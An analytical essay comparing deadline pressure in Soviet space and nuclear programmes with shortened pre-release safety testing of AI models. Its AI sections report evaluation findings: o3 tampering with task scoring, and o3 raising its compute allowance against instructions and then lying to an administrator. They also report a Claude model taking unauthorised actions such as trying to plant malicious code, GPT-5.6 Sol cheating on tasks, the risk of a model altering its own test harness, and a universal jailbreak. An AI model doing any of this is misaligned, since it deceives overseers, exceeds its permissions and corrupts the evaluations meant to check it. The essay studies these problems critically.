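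On 20 April every official confirmed that his system was ready. Kirillov reported again, this time with no reservations, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Final decision to launch Soyuz-1*. Engineers may have dealt with his complaints in six days, or he may have seen no point in repeating them. The third objector Siddiqi names was Lieutenant-General Aleksandr Mrykin, a senior official at the space industry's main research institute, but none of the three could persuade a meeting to side with him.

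### The flight and the parachute

Soyuz 1 lifted off before dawn on 23 April. One of its two solar panels snagged and stayed shut, and a sensor it needed to orient itself fogged over. Before the launch, officials had agreed to cancel the second ship, Soyuz 2, if the rendezvous system failed or the solar panels supplied too little power. They kept to this and called off Soyuz 2. Two of its crew were bitterly disappointed and blamed the State Commission for "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

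After an automatic attempt to return to Earth failed, Komarov lined up the ship by eye against the horizon, which he had never trained to do. He fired the engine correctly, but the parachutes then failed.

Siddiqi explains the failure in the second part of his article for The Space Review. The main parachute was packed tightly in a container inside the capsule. When the container's lid came off high above the ground, the pressure inside it fell to that of the thin air outside, while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container's walls inward and jammed the main parachute. The drogue, a small parachute that came out first to slow the capsule and then pull out the main one, could not pull hard enough to free it. The reserve parachute came out underneath the drogue, tangled with it and never filled. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour.

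Ustinov headed the investigation himself, and Mishin was a member. On 20 June, a group under Viktor Utkin, the head of an aviation research institute, finished its study of the landing. The three test flights had not revealed the fault because the first ship blew up before re-entry, the second never left the ground, and the third came down with a hole in it, which evened out the pressure. Investigators attributed the success of the earlier drop tests to chance. They recommended a larger, cone-shaped container with polished walls, and a separate system for releasing the drogue in an emergency.

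Engineers also shared an unofficial explanation. Boris Chertok, Mishin's deputy, wrote that workers had baked the capsule's protective coating without covering the parachute containers, apparently because the covers were not ready, which left the containers' inside walls rough and sticky. Some of the factory's workers angrily denied this. Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute wrongly. The parachute's chief designer lost his job, although his organisation would not have been at fault if Chertok's explanation was correct.

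The second ship had the same defect, whether the official explanation or Chertok's is right. Cancelling its launch almost certainly saved the lives of its three cosmonauts, though nobody knew this at the time. If the official explanation is right, another uncrewed flight might also have saved Komarov. With a sound heat shield, that flight would have been the first to bring an airtight Soyuz capsule back from space under its parachute. The engineers gave it up in February, well before the list of 101 anomalies, and if haste led to Komarov's death, it was probably through that decision.

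### The memo with 203 faults

The best-known version of Soyuz 1 is simpler and more dramatic. It comes from *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, and Robert Krulwich retold it on NPR's website in 2011. In this version, Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, gives a KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, a memo asking for a postponement. Officials suppress it and punish everyone who has read it. Komarov expects to die but flies anyway, because they will send Gagarin if he refuses. He falls to Earth "crying in rage" at the people who have killed him. In Vice's retelling, cosmonauts and engineers wrote the ten-page memo, and the spacecraft had 203 known faults.

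The story of the memo depends on Russayev. *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (Wolchover, 2011) quoted the space historian Robert Pearlman, who said that nobody had heard of Russayev before and that nobody had yet verified his account. Krulwich came to suspect that Bizony and his co-author on the book had never spoken to Russayev. Bizony replied in SpaceNews that they had interviewed Russayev, who also appeared in their 1997 BBC documentary, and that they considered him reliable. His reply seems to settle whether they met Russayev, but the story still depends on Russayev's memory alone.

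The evidence against the screams is much stronger. Komarov is calm on the recordings, and his last reports are about his engine, his seat belt and the separation of the ship's modules. Siddiqi points out that he could not have broadcast from the falling capsule to anyone in range, because the antennas for that stage were in the parachute lines. The CIA's memorandum from the same day, *Death of Soviet Cosmonaut Komarov* (1967), also quotes his report that everything was okay. Bizony admitted that he wished he had given less weight to a former American intelligence employee's claim to have heard Komarov in distress.

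According to Mishin's notes, it was Komarov who insisted on a quick move to crewed flights at a meeting on 17 January 1967. Chertok heard similar impatience from Gagarin. The January meeting came before the third test ship landed with a hole in it, so the notes don't show what Komarov thought in April. In March, Kamanin mentioned that some cosmonauts had at one point doubted the ship. Ustinov is also said to have threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations and rank if he refused to fly, but Anatoly Zak, who writes RussianSpaceWeb, found the story difficult to corroborate.

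Even without the memo, the documented record is bad, because the designers flew a man in a ship that had never completed a successful test flight. But according to the diaries and minutes, most of the engineers voted for the crewed flight and the pilots were eager to go, so the responsibility was shared more widely than in the popular version, where leaders force a date on people who all know better. Some of those votes may have been insincere, since the system did little to encourage dissent, and Siddiqi thinks that Mishin and his colleagues clearly lacked full confidence in the ship.

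### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success made Google and Microsoft hurry. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Early users found that the Bing chatbot could give hostile replies in long conversations, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

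Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defended releasing an imperfect product. "You have to get it out and test it with people," he told Axios that month, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Center had instead recommended that companies keep new products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them and made them safe. In Mehdi's view, an early launch doesn't cut testing short, because some testing can only start at launch. Kamanin's satisfaction at faults that needed a pilot is somewhat similar, although a Bing user could leave a nasty exchange far more easily than a pilot could leave a faulty spacecraft.

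Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. By December 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and become willing to take more risk. Employees said the leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still had to score 100 per cent, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for a launch.

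Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that a pilot who followed its landing instructions would often have crashed. In February, nearly 7,000 people saw an internal message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and begged the company not to launch it. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. Bard opened to the public soon afterwards.

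Gennai said the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she added risks to her reviewers' list and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

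This is good evidence about who decided and which competitor they had in mind. It is weaker evidence about whether testing was shortened, because Bloomberg did not report how many days the reviewers had or how many they would have had without the code red. The reviewers found the problems before the launch but did not have the authority to act on them.

### GPT-4o

The deadline for GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, was more like a Soviet one. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post report based on three anonymous sources and reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said.

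The release was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's safety framework, and the testers did all the evaluations in one week. The one-week duration is the best-supported fact in the story because a representative of the testing team confirmed it. He also spoke anonymously, but he was defending the company. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week had been enough. Employees had expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company had treated the tests as an afterthought.

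The representative also described how the team had prepared. In April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the testers began rehearsing so that they could start "the moment we have the model". They booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

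These preparations suggest that the testers knew the date before they had the model and were waiting for the model to arrive. The testing window may therefore have been short because the leaders chose an early date, because the developers finished late, or both. The reason is unclear from the representative's account.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said it had done extensive internal and external tests, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that these tests would delay the model's new voice feature until the autumn. Held also promised more time for testing in future, but this is hard to believe given the short testing window for OpenAI's o3 model a year later.

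The launch came one day before Google opened its annual developer conference, whose date was public. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to announce first, and plaintiffs have since alleged that it moved the launch forward to do so. But the Post attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders without mentioning the conference, and two companies that tend to announce things in spring could choose adjacent days by chance. Ruling that out would require OpenAI's internal schedules.

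### OpenAI's own "code red"

Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 to great acclaim. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had used the same term about ChatGPT three years before, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in Fortune. Altman put projects such as advertising on hold so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

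By the end of that week, The Verge had cited people familiar with the plans as saying that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th (TMTPost, *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*). OpenAI did not respond to The Verge before publication. It released the model on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the release was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

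Simo and The Verge's sources could both be right. OpenAI must have been working on the model before the memo, since building one takes more than ten days, but competition may still have moved the release date. If the release was originally planned for December, the date moved by less than three weeks.

Nothing in this episode shows that OpenAI cut safety tests. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some workers apparently wanted to postpone the release, but their reason was to develop the model further. The "code red" is therefore reasonable evidence that a rival can move a launch date, but it is only a reason to ask about the tests.

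### Who wanted the date, and whether it could move

In each of these cases, the people who set the date ranked above the people who ran the tests. Mishin also needed agreement from outside his bureau. The State Commission, the ministry, the Military-Industrial Commission and the party's Central Committee all had a part in approving Soyuz 1, and he still sought Brezhnev's approval. OpenAI's leaders could have delayed GPT-4o by a month without asking anyone outside the company, so their date was easier to change than Mishin's, and it is harder for them to blame someone else for it.

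Subordinates sometimes want the early date as much as their superiors do. Komarov pressed for crewed flights, most of Mishin's colleagues gave up a test flight that would have taken more time, and the crew of Soyuz 2 resented being kept on the ground. They could have been eager for political reasons, because careers in the programme depended on success, but pilots who had survived dangerous early flights may simply have wanted to fly. The Soviets had also brought a date forward before, in the R-16 rocket programme in 1960.

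At Google, too, some staff thought new technology should be released as soon as possible so that public feedback could improve it. Otherwise, the AI reports contain mostly complaints about haste. This may reflect who talks to journalists, because an engineer who is happy with a launch date has little reason to contact one. Komarov's impatience became known decades later, through Mishin's notes. If someone at OpenAI offered to have GPT-4o ready sooner, the evidence is probably in a message that no outsider has seen.

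All the dates could move, some more easily than others. The Soyuz launch slipped by more than three months while tests were failing. Once fuelling had begun, the launch was moved forward by a day or two, to 23 April, and the rocket lifted off at the time set in the timetable dated 18 April. According to The Verge's report, reproduced by techyes, OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, shortages of server capacity or rivals' announcements. GPT-5.2 came out two days after the date in that report.

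OpenAI could also keep a date and change the product. The fallback for GPT-4o was an older version, and the company released the model without its new voice feature. Mishin could not do the same with Soyuz, at least not for May Day. Another uncrewed flight was the obvious substitute, but Siddiqi notes that it would hardly have counted for such an occasion. The holiday therefore required a crewed flight, though the tests had not shown that Soyuz could carry a crew safely.

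Safety concerns have also held back whole models. In 2019 OpenAI judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release publicly, as The Decoder recalls, and in September 2026 it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The American government had also begun to influence release dates. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for one customer at a time. As in the Soviet Union, a government was involved in the schedule, but it was asking for a slower release.

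### Anniversaries and competitors

Competition and a fixed calendar date both influenced the Soyuz 1 launch, and the same may be true of GPT-4o's release. Siddiqi concludes that the American lead "ultimately" explains the decision to fly Soyuz 1, and treats the holiday as a further reason. If OpenAI was trying to get in ahead of Google, it was also working to a calendar date, because Google's event was held every year on a date as firm as May Day's.

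The Apollo fire doesn't settle whether the Soviet planners launched in April because of competition with the Americans or because of other deadlines. By outside estimates, the fire gave them at least a year's relief from the American programme. If they had only been afraid of falling further behind, they could have used a few weeks of that time for another uncrewed flight. Their decision to go ahead suggests that the holiday, the summit or the November lunar deadline helped set the date. But they may also have seen the fire as a chance to overtake the Americans, which would have given them a reason to hurry.

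The two kinds of deadline differ in how far ahead people can plan. Mishin's bureau knew when May Day was and could work out whether there was time for another test flight. An AI company may get only a few days' warning of a rival's launch, or none. Rivals also respond to one another, so one company's hurry can bring forward another's deadline, whereas the date of May Day was fixed. ChatGPT led to Google's code red, and Google's recovery led to OpenAI's.

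The consequences of missing the date also differ. A flight a week after May Day would have lost its connection with the holiday completely, while OpenAI lost very little by releasing GPT-5.2 on the 11th instead of the 9th. In an ordinary commercial race, each extra day of testing does a company fairly little harm, so allowing a few more days should be easier for it than it was for the Soviet planners. This doesn't apply when a company aims to launch just before a rival's event. Two more days of tests on GPT-4o would have put its launch on the day after Google's conference opened.

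## Whether a fixed date weakens the tests

The best-known claim that launch dates have weakened an AI company's safety tests is about OpenAI, and comes from a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that relied on eight unnamed people. Firmer evidence comes from outside evaluators, who have published dates on which they received models. The Soviet evidence includes émigrés' accounts of factory life, official files, and the dates on which nuclear reactors first supplied power.

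### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The eight people were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before it came out in March 2023. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was giving testers only days, in some cases less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

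The lost months might matter because GPT-4's testers found dangerous abilities only two months in, according to a person familiar with the tests whom Windows Central cited. With only a week, they would presumably have missed these abilities.

The sources also complained that the tests were not thorough enough, describing fewer resources as well as less time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One disputed test involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. A tester might fine-tune a model on biology, for example, to learn how much help a determined group could get from it. This takes custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety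 report on o3-mini, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-4o could do a specific biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

OpenAI defended its automated tests and its use of checkpoints. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also said that no standard required fine-tuning, that it followed best practice, and that it documented its methods.

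Comparing six months with a few days sets the longest testing window on record against some of the shortest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had few established tests for dangerous abilities, and it may have spent much of the six months working out what to look for. The company didn't have to repeat that work for o3. The windows also didn't shrink steadily in between, since GPT-4o had only one week of catastrophic-risk tests in 2024. Each of the eight sources may have described their own work accurately without having seen anyone else's.

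The complaint about fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because extra staff and faster computers can't make up for a test that nobody runs. But the sources did not establish that OpenAI skipped the test because of the date, and it may have done so because the test is expensive.

### The windows that evaluators have reported

METR had more time to test o3 than some of the Financial Times's sources did. It tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and its work "spanned 15 days", according to OpenAI's system card for the models. METR's own figure was "only three weeks", which may well be the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks.

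METR still wrote that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. It expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. It added that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's statement is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, because METR made it under its own name while depending on OpenAI for access to future models.

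Several later testing windows are also on record. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists many of them, but it is a second-hand source that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. METR has published its own dates for three of OpenAI's models. The government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

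| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Access a week before release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
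| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | British institute | Access a week before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | British institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | American center | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | British institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
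| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | American center | One week | miclchen |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days with o1-preview to about three weeks of work on GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. This differs from the continuing decline that the Financial Times report implied. The British institute's time with Claude models fell over the winter of 2025–26. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came to about 20 business days, the period given as appropriate in the European Union's code of practice for most evaluations of the gravest risks.

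These figures cover only disclosed cases, and the undisclosed windows could be shorter or longer. They also mix the time between access and launch with the time available for testing. An evaluator who gets a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it, because the developer needs time to read the results before then.

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, gives an idea of how much of a window testers can really use:

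- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another, and four days later it learned that this one was final.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

The evaluation officially lasted two weeks, but METR had only two days between the notice about the bug and its preliminary report. Nearly all its published results came from after the notice. METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, which it did not verify, to answer some of its questions, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning.

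METR still judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, partly because its performance fit the existing trend. This supports the argument that testers don't need to start from scratch with every update. The argument would be weaker for a model that broke the trend, and METR said it could not rule out such breaks.

### Checks that testers dropped or could not finish

The clearest case of a missing check concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the right experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule on 5 February without that assessment. It disclosed this, which a Soviet factory director would not have done, but only on the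 day of the launch.

Anthropic also said that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix the software that tested Opus 4.6. A model with bad intentions could in principle use such a job to alter its own results. Anthropic had found no sign of such intentions and didn't think the risk was significant this time. But it warned that while schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A company has little reason to invent an admission like this, so the admission deserves more weight than the company's assurances.

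A fixed date also complicates OpenAI's argument about automation. Automated tests save time, but somebody has to maintain them, and a team short of time will be tempted to give that work to the model as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. He also considered a few days too short for outside testers, though he thought he would probably have been fine with releasing the model if the testing had been done properly.

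A short test can find a serious fault but leave its repair unchecked. In April 2026 Britain's institute attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were supposed to stop ordinary users from getting help with cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. The institute was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A technical obstacle could have caused this as easily as the launch date, but a schedule that leaves time to find faults and none to check repairs would also leave the final version unverified.

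Sometimes outside testers get no time at all before a release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous Mythos model took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, in one case trying to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic had then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. The refusal may therefore have had nothing to do with lack of time.

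Other evaluators were still short of time in July 2026, when some told Axios that they had days to test models instead of the weeks they once had. Shared connections and usage limits further reduce how much testing they can do. Good tests have also become more expensive to prepare. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. More testing time wouldn't solve that problem. Chan, the former METR researcher, attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive tests to evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill.

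### How long it takes to find a fault

The disagreement between OpenAI and its critics depends on how long testers need to find a fault that matters, which nobody has measured properly.

Suppose that a model has one dangerous ability that the testers don't know about, and that each day of testing is equally likely to reveal it, however long they have already been looking. If finding it takes 60 days on average, the chance that they have found it by day *t* is

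1 − exp(−*t*/60)

where exp(−*t*/60) is the chance that it is still hidden. After 7 days the testers have an 11 per cent chance of having found it. After 15 days, METR's time with o3, they have a 22 per cent chance, and after 180 days, about what GPT-4's testers had, a 95 per cent chance.

If automation makes the search ten times as fast, the average falls to 6 days. The testers then have a 69 per cent chance within a week, and they reach 95 per cent in 18 days. The one-week chance is much better than 11 per cent, but still below the 95 per cent that six months gives at the old speed. To match that in a week, the testers would have to work about 26 times as fast, because 180 days is about 26 weeks.

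The case made by OpenAI's critics depends on an average discovery time of about 60 days for today's models. That figure matches the story about GPT-4, but one discovery is a very weak basis for an average. If the search worked as in the example, a single discovery on day 60 would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any average from about 16 days to more than six years. People may also remember that discovery because it took so long. Perhaps the testers did not look in the right place until the second month, in which case a better plan would have found the ability sooner.

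OpenAI's argument depends on automation speeding up the search for the faults that matter. Automated tests are good at repeating questions somebody has already thought of. They may be much worse at finding an ability nobody expected, which is what a long period of expert probing is for. If automation speeds up the search for half of all faults by ten times and does nothing for the other half, the average chance of finding a fault within a week is 40 per cent. Usage limits also reduce the chance of finding a fault. If testers could make only a third as many attempts per day as they planned, their chance would fall from 69 per cent to 32 per cent.

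The example has a single fault, but a real model may have many. With ten separate faults, each taking 60 days to find on average, testers would have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first week, but would still miss about nine of the ten. The evaluators of o3 did find problems. METR caught the model tampering with the scoring of one programming task in 5 of 24 runs. Apollo caught it raising its own computing allowance from 100 credits to 500, against instructions, and then lying about it to an administrator. These findings show that a short test has some value, but they aren't evidence that the evaluators had found most of the problems.

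Some faults, such as misbehaviour that a model shows only when it isn't being tested, don't fit the formula, because more time doesn't make them more likely to appear. METR (2026) had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Extra weeks would have given it more attempts, but it would still have had to decide how to treat those in which the model cheated.

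The formula also leaves out what happens after testers find a fault. Developers need time to repair it and testers need time to check the repair, as with GPT-5.5. Finding a fault on the last day may not help anyone unless the company is willing to move the date.

### Storming

Soviet factory managers met this problem every month. Berliner and later economists, who relied heavily on interviews with émigrés, described a recurring cycle. A factory needed steel or components in the first week, but its suppliers had been rushing to finish by the last day of the previous month, so deliveries came late and workers had little to do. Once the parts arrived, managers ordered overtime and cancelled days off, because narrowly missing the target could cost them their whole bonus. The rush left workers exhausted and machines in need of repair, so the next month also started slowly.

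*Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000), a study of how the Soviet armed forces accepted weapons from industry, offers a good explanation of why quality in particular suffered when hurried managers could, in theory, have saved time anywhere. Ministries strictly enforced quantities, which were easy to count. Knowledge of quality stayed with the people who made the goods and the people who used them. Reports passed up through several levels of officials, each of whom wanted to show a fulfilled plan, so defects were left out and users' complaints sounded like grumbling. A manager who skimped on checks might therefore never be found out, while one who missed the date or the quantity would be found out at once.

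AI releases have a similar imbalance. Anyone can see whether a company launched its model before a rival's event, but very few people know if its testers ran one round of fine-tuning or three.

Soviet managers could also get around a deadline by lying about the date. Berliner's informants, cited in Harrison, said that besides prolonging the day, managers frequently "borrowed" output by counting goods from the next period towards the current plan. Managers rarely risked inventing goods outright, which was a serious crime. In later surveys, former officials and managers agreed that false reports were common but usually small. Stephen Shenfield, one of the researchers, suggested that managers cheated more when the plan was more ambitious.

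Both tricks make the statistics harder to interpret. They move output on paper to the end of the period, so a factory's reports could show a bigger rush than its workers had experienced. A false date also sometimes helped the product, because a manager who reported a machine as finished on 31 December but finished it on 5 January had five more days to test it.

Good figures on how defects varied with the day of the month are hard to find. The army's rejections at arms factories after the war show that much Soviet output was poor, but not that the poor goods were made in the last week of the month. Hedrick Smith, who reported from Moscow for the New York Times in the 1970s, wrote that shoppers preferred appliances made before the fifteenth. Shoppers had a strong interest in being right about this, but the evidence is anecdotal.

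The best measurement of such an effect may come from the United States, where federal agencies generally lose money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that the agencies spent almost five times as much in the last week as in an average week of the rest of the year, and that the computer projects they bought that week received substantially lower quality ratings. The study covers purchasing rather than safety tests, but it links a fixed date to worse work in a country without a plan target, which supports the view that ownership makes little difference.

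### When the RBMK reactors started up

Large construction projects also had to be ready by the end of the plan year, which was 31 December, and their completion dates are much easier to check than a factory's monthly output. The RBMK was the type of nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Soviet engineers connected 17 of them to the electricity grid, at five power stations, between 1973 and 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database gives these months for their first connections:

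| Month | Reactors connected |
|---|---|
| January | Kursk 2 (1979), Smolensk 3 (1990) |
| February | Leningrad 4 (1981) |
| May | Smolensk 2 (1985) |
| July | Leningrad 2 (1975) |
| August | Ignalina 2 (1987) |
| September | Chernobyl 1 (1977) |
| October | Kursk 3 (1983) |
| December | Leningrad 1 (1973), Kursk 1 (1976), Chernobyl 2 (1978), Leningrad 3 (1979), Chernobyl 3 (1981), Smolensk 1 (1982), Chernobyl 4 (1983), Ignalina 1 (1983), Kursk 4 (1985) |

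Nine of the 17 reactors first supplied power in December. If the dates had been spread evenly, about 1.4 would have fallen in each month. The probability of nine or more in December by chance is about 1 in 400,000. That calculation treats the reactors as fully independent, although the same ministries and some of the same builders worked on several of them. No reasonable correction for this would make nine a likely result.

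The end of the plan year explains the number of December connections better than winter demand does, though winter may explain part of the pattern. Soviet demand for electricity rose in the cold months, so planners had a practical reason to want new reactors then, and 12 of the 17 connections fell between November and February. But if winter demand were the only cause, about three of those 12 should have fallen in December. Nine did, and none fell in November. A planner who was worried about the winter would also have aimed for the autumn, because a new reactor needs weeks or months after its first connection to reach full power.

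The power workers also had a holiday in December, which fell on the 22nd until 1980. Two of the reactors, Leningrad 1 and Chernobyl 2, first supplied power on the 21st, but with only two cases this could easily be a coincidence.

The exact dates are weaker evidence of storming than the months alone. Ignalina 1, in Lithuania, was connected on 31 December 1983, which looks like a clear case of storming. But four of the nine reactors started supplying power between 2 and 9 December, when their builders still had more than three weeks left. The builders may have planned it that way to complete the paperwork by the end of the year.

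Bunched dates are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that anyone cut a test. Engineers continue to test a reactor after its first connection, as they raise its power in stages. A team could therefore connect it in December to satisfy the plan and carry out the remaining tests properly in the spring. It could also have rushed the welding or the concrete work without shortening the tests. The date when officials accepted the reactor as finished mattered more for testing. They accepted Chernobyl 4 at the end of 1983, before a safety test of its turbine had been completed successfully, but this one case doesn't show what happened at all nine reactors.

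Historians could investigate this further using the acceptance documents, which should list the tests still outstanding when officials signed. If the December reactors had more outstanding tests than the other eight, the date probably did weaken the tests. But historians would need to read the documents with some suspicion. According to Harrison and Simonov, the investor and the builder of a Soviet plant in the 1930s tended to conceal breaches of contract together, and the bank officials meant to check on them had the resources to inspect only the paperwork.

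## Who can stop a launch

Extra days of testing improve safety only if someone can refuse to go ahead when the results are bad. In the Soviet missile programme, the State Commission formally held that power. The chairman of the R-16's commission knew the missile had several serious faults but went ahead, and it exploded on its pad on 24 October 1960. OpenAI delayed one model in August 2026 and shelved another in September, so someone there can stop a launch, but it is less clear whether they could do so against the wishes of the people who set the date.

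Accounts of the R-16 combine official documents with memoirs by survivors, some of whom had their own conduct to defend. Most of the evidence on OpenAI's delays comes from OpenAI.

### How the R-16 exploded

The R-16 was a long-range nuclear missile, the Soviet answer to the American Atlas. Chertok wrote that its first launch was due in July 1961 and that its engineers were ahead of schedule. Then, by his account, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Revolution. This cut about eight months from the schedule. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which retells Chertok's account, blames Nedelin's desire for glory. Chertok worked for a rival design bureau, but RussianSpaceWeb also gives the anniversary as the goal. It describes the missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, as equally keen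 to present Khrushchev with a successful launch.

Nedelin also chaired the State Commission, and Yangel was one of his three deputies. Of the 18 members, eight were chief designers or their deputies. At least four others held posts in the armed forces or the Ministry of Defence, where Nedelin was a deputy minister.

In September Yangel sent the first missile to the launch range with many technical problems unsolved. Engineers struggled with its new flight control system until 20 October and moved the missile to the pad the next morning. On 23 October the launch crew filled the tanks with poisonous propellants that ignited on contact with each other. Everyone without a job to do should then have left, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 other people stayed. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, did not feel able to enforce the safety rules in front of his superior.

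After fuelling, the crew could not easily call off the launch. It had no procedure for draining the propellants, which were so corrosive that a drained missile would have been useless for another attempt. The crew soon found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute. The technical managers called the leak acceptable as long as it was contained, and they posted men from a chemical unit to do so.

A worse fault followed that day. Membranes kept the propellants in the tanks out of the pipes to the engines, and small explosive charges burst them shortly before launch. When the crew sent a command to burst the membranes on one of the second stage's pipes, faults in the control panel caused the charges to burst those on the first stage's fuel pipe instead. The missile could now stand fuelled for two days at most. Minutes later, charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves,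 and the device that distributed electrical power failed.

Gerchik later said that his team had proposed draining the missile and removing it from the pad, but the managers refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do that in a nuclear war. Gerchik had failed to clear the pad, so he had a reason to remember himself as cautious. The managers did stop work at about six that evening so that technicians could replace the valves and the distributor, and postponed the launch until the next day.

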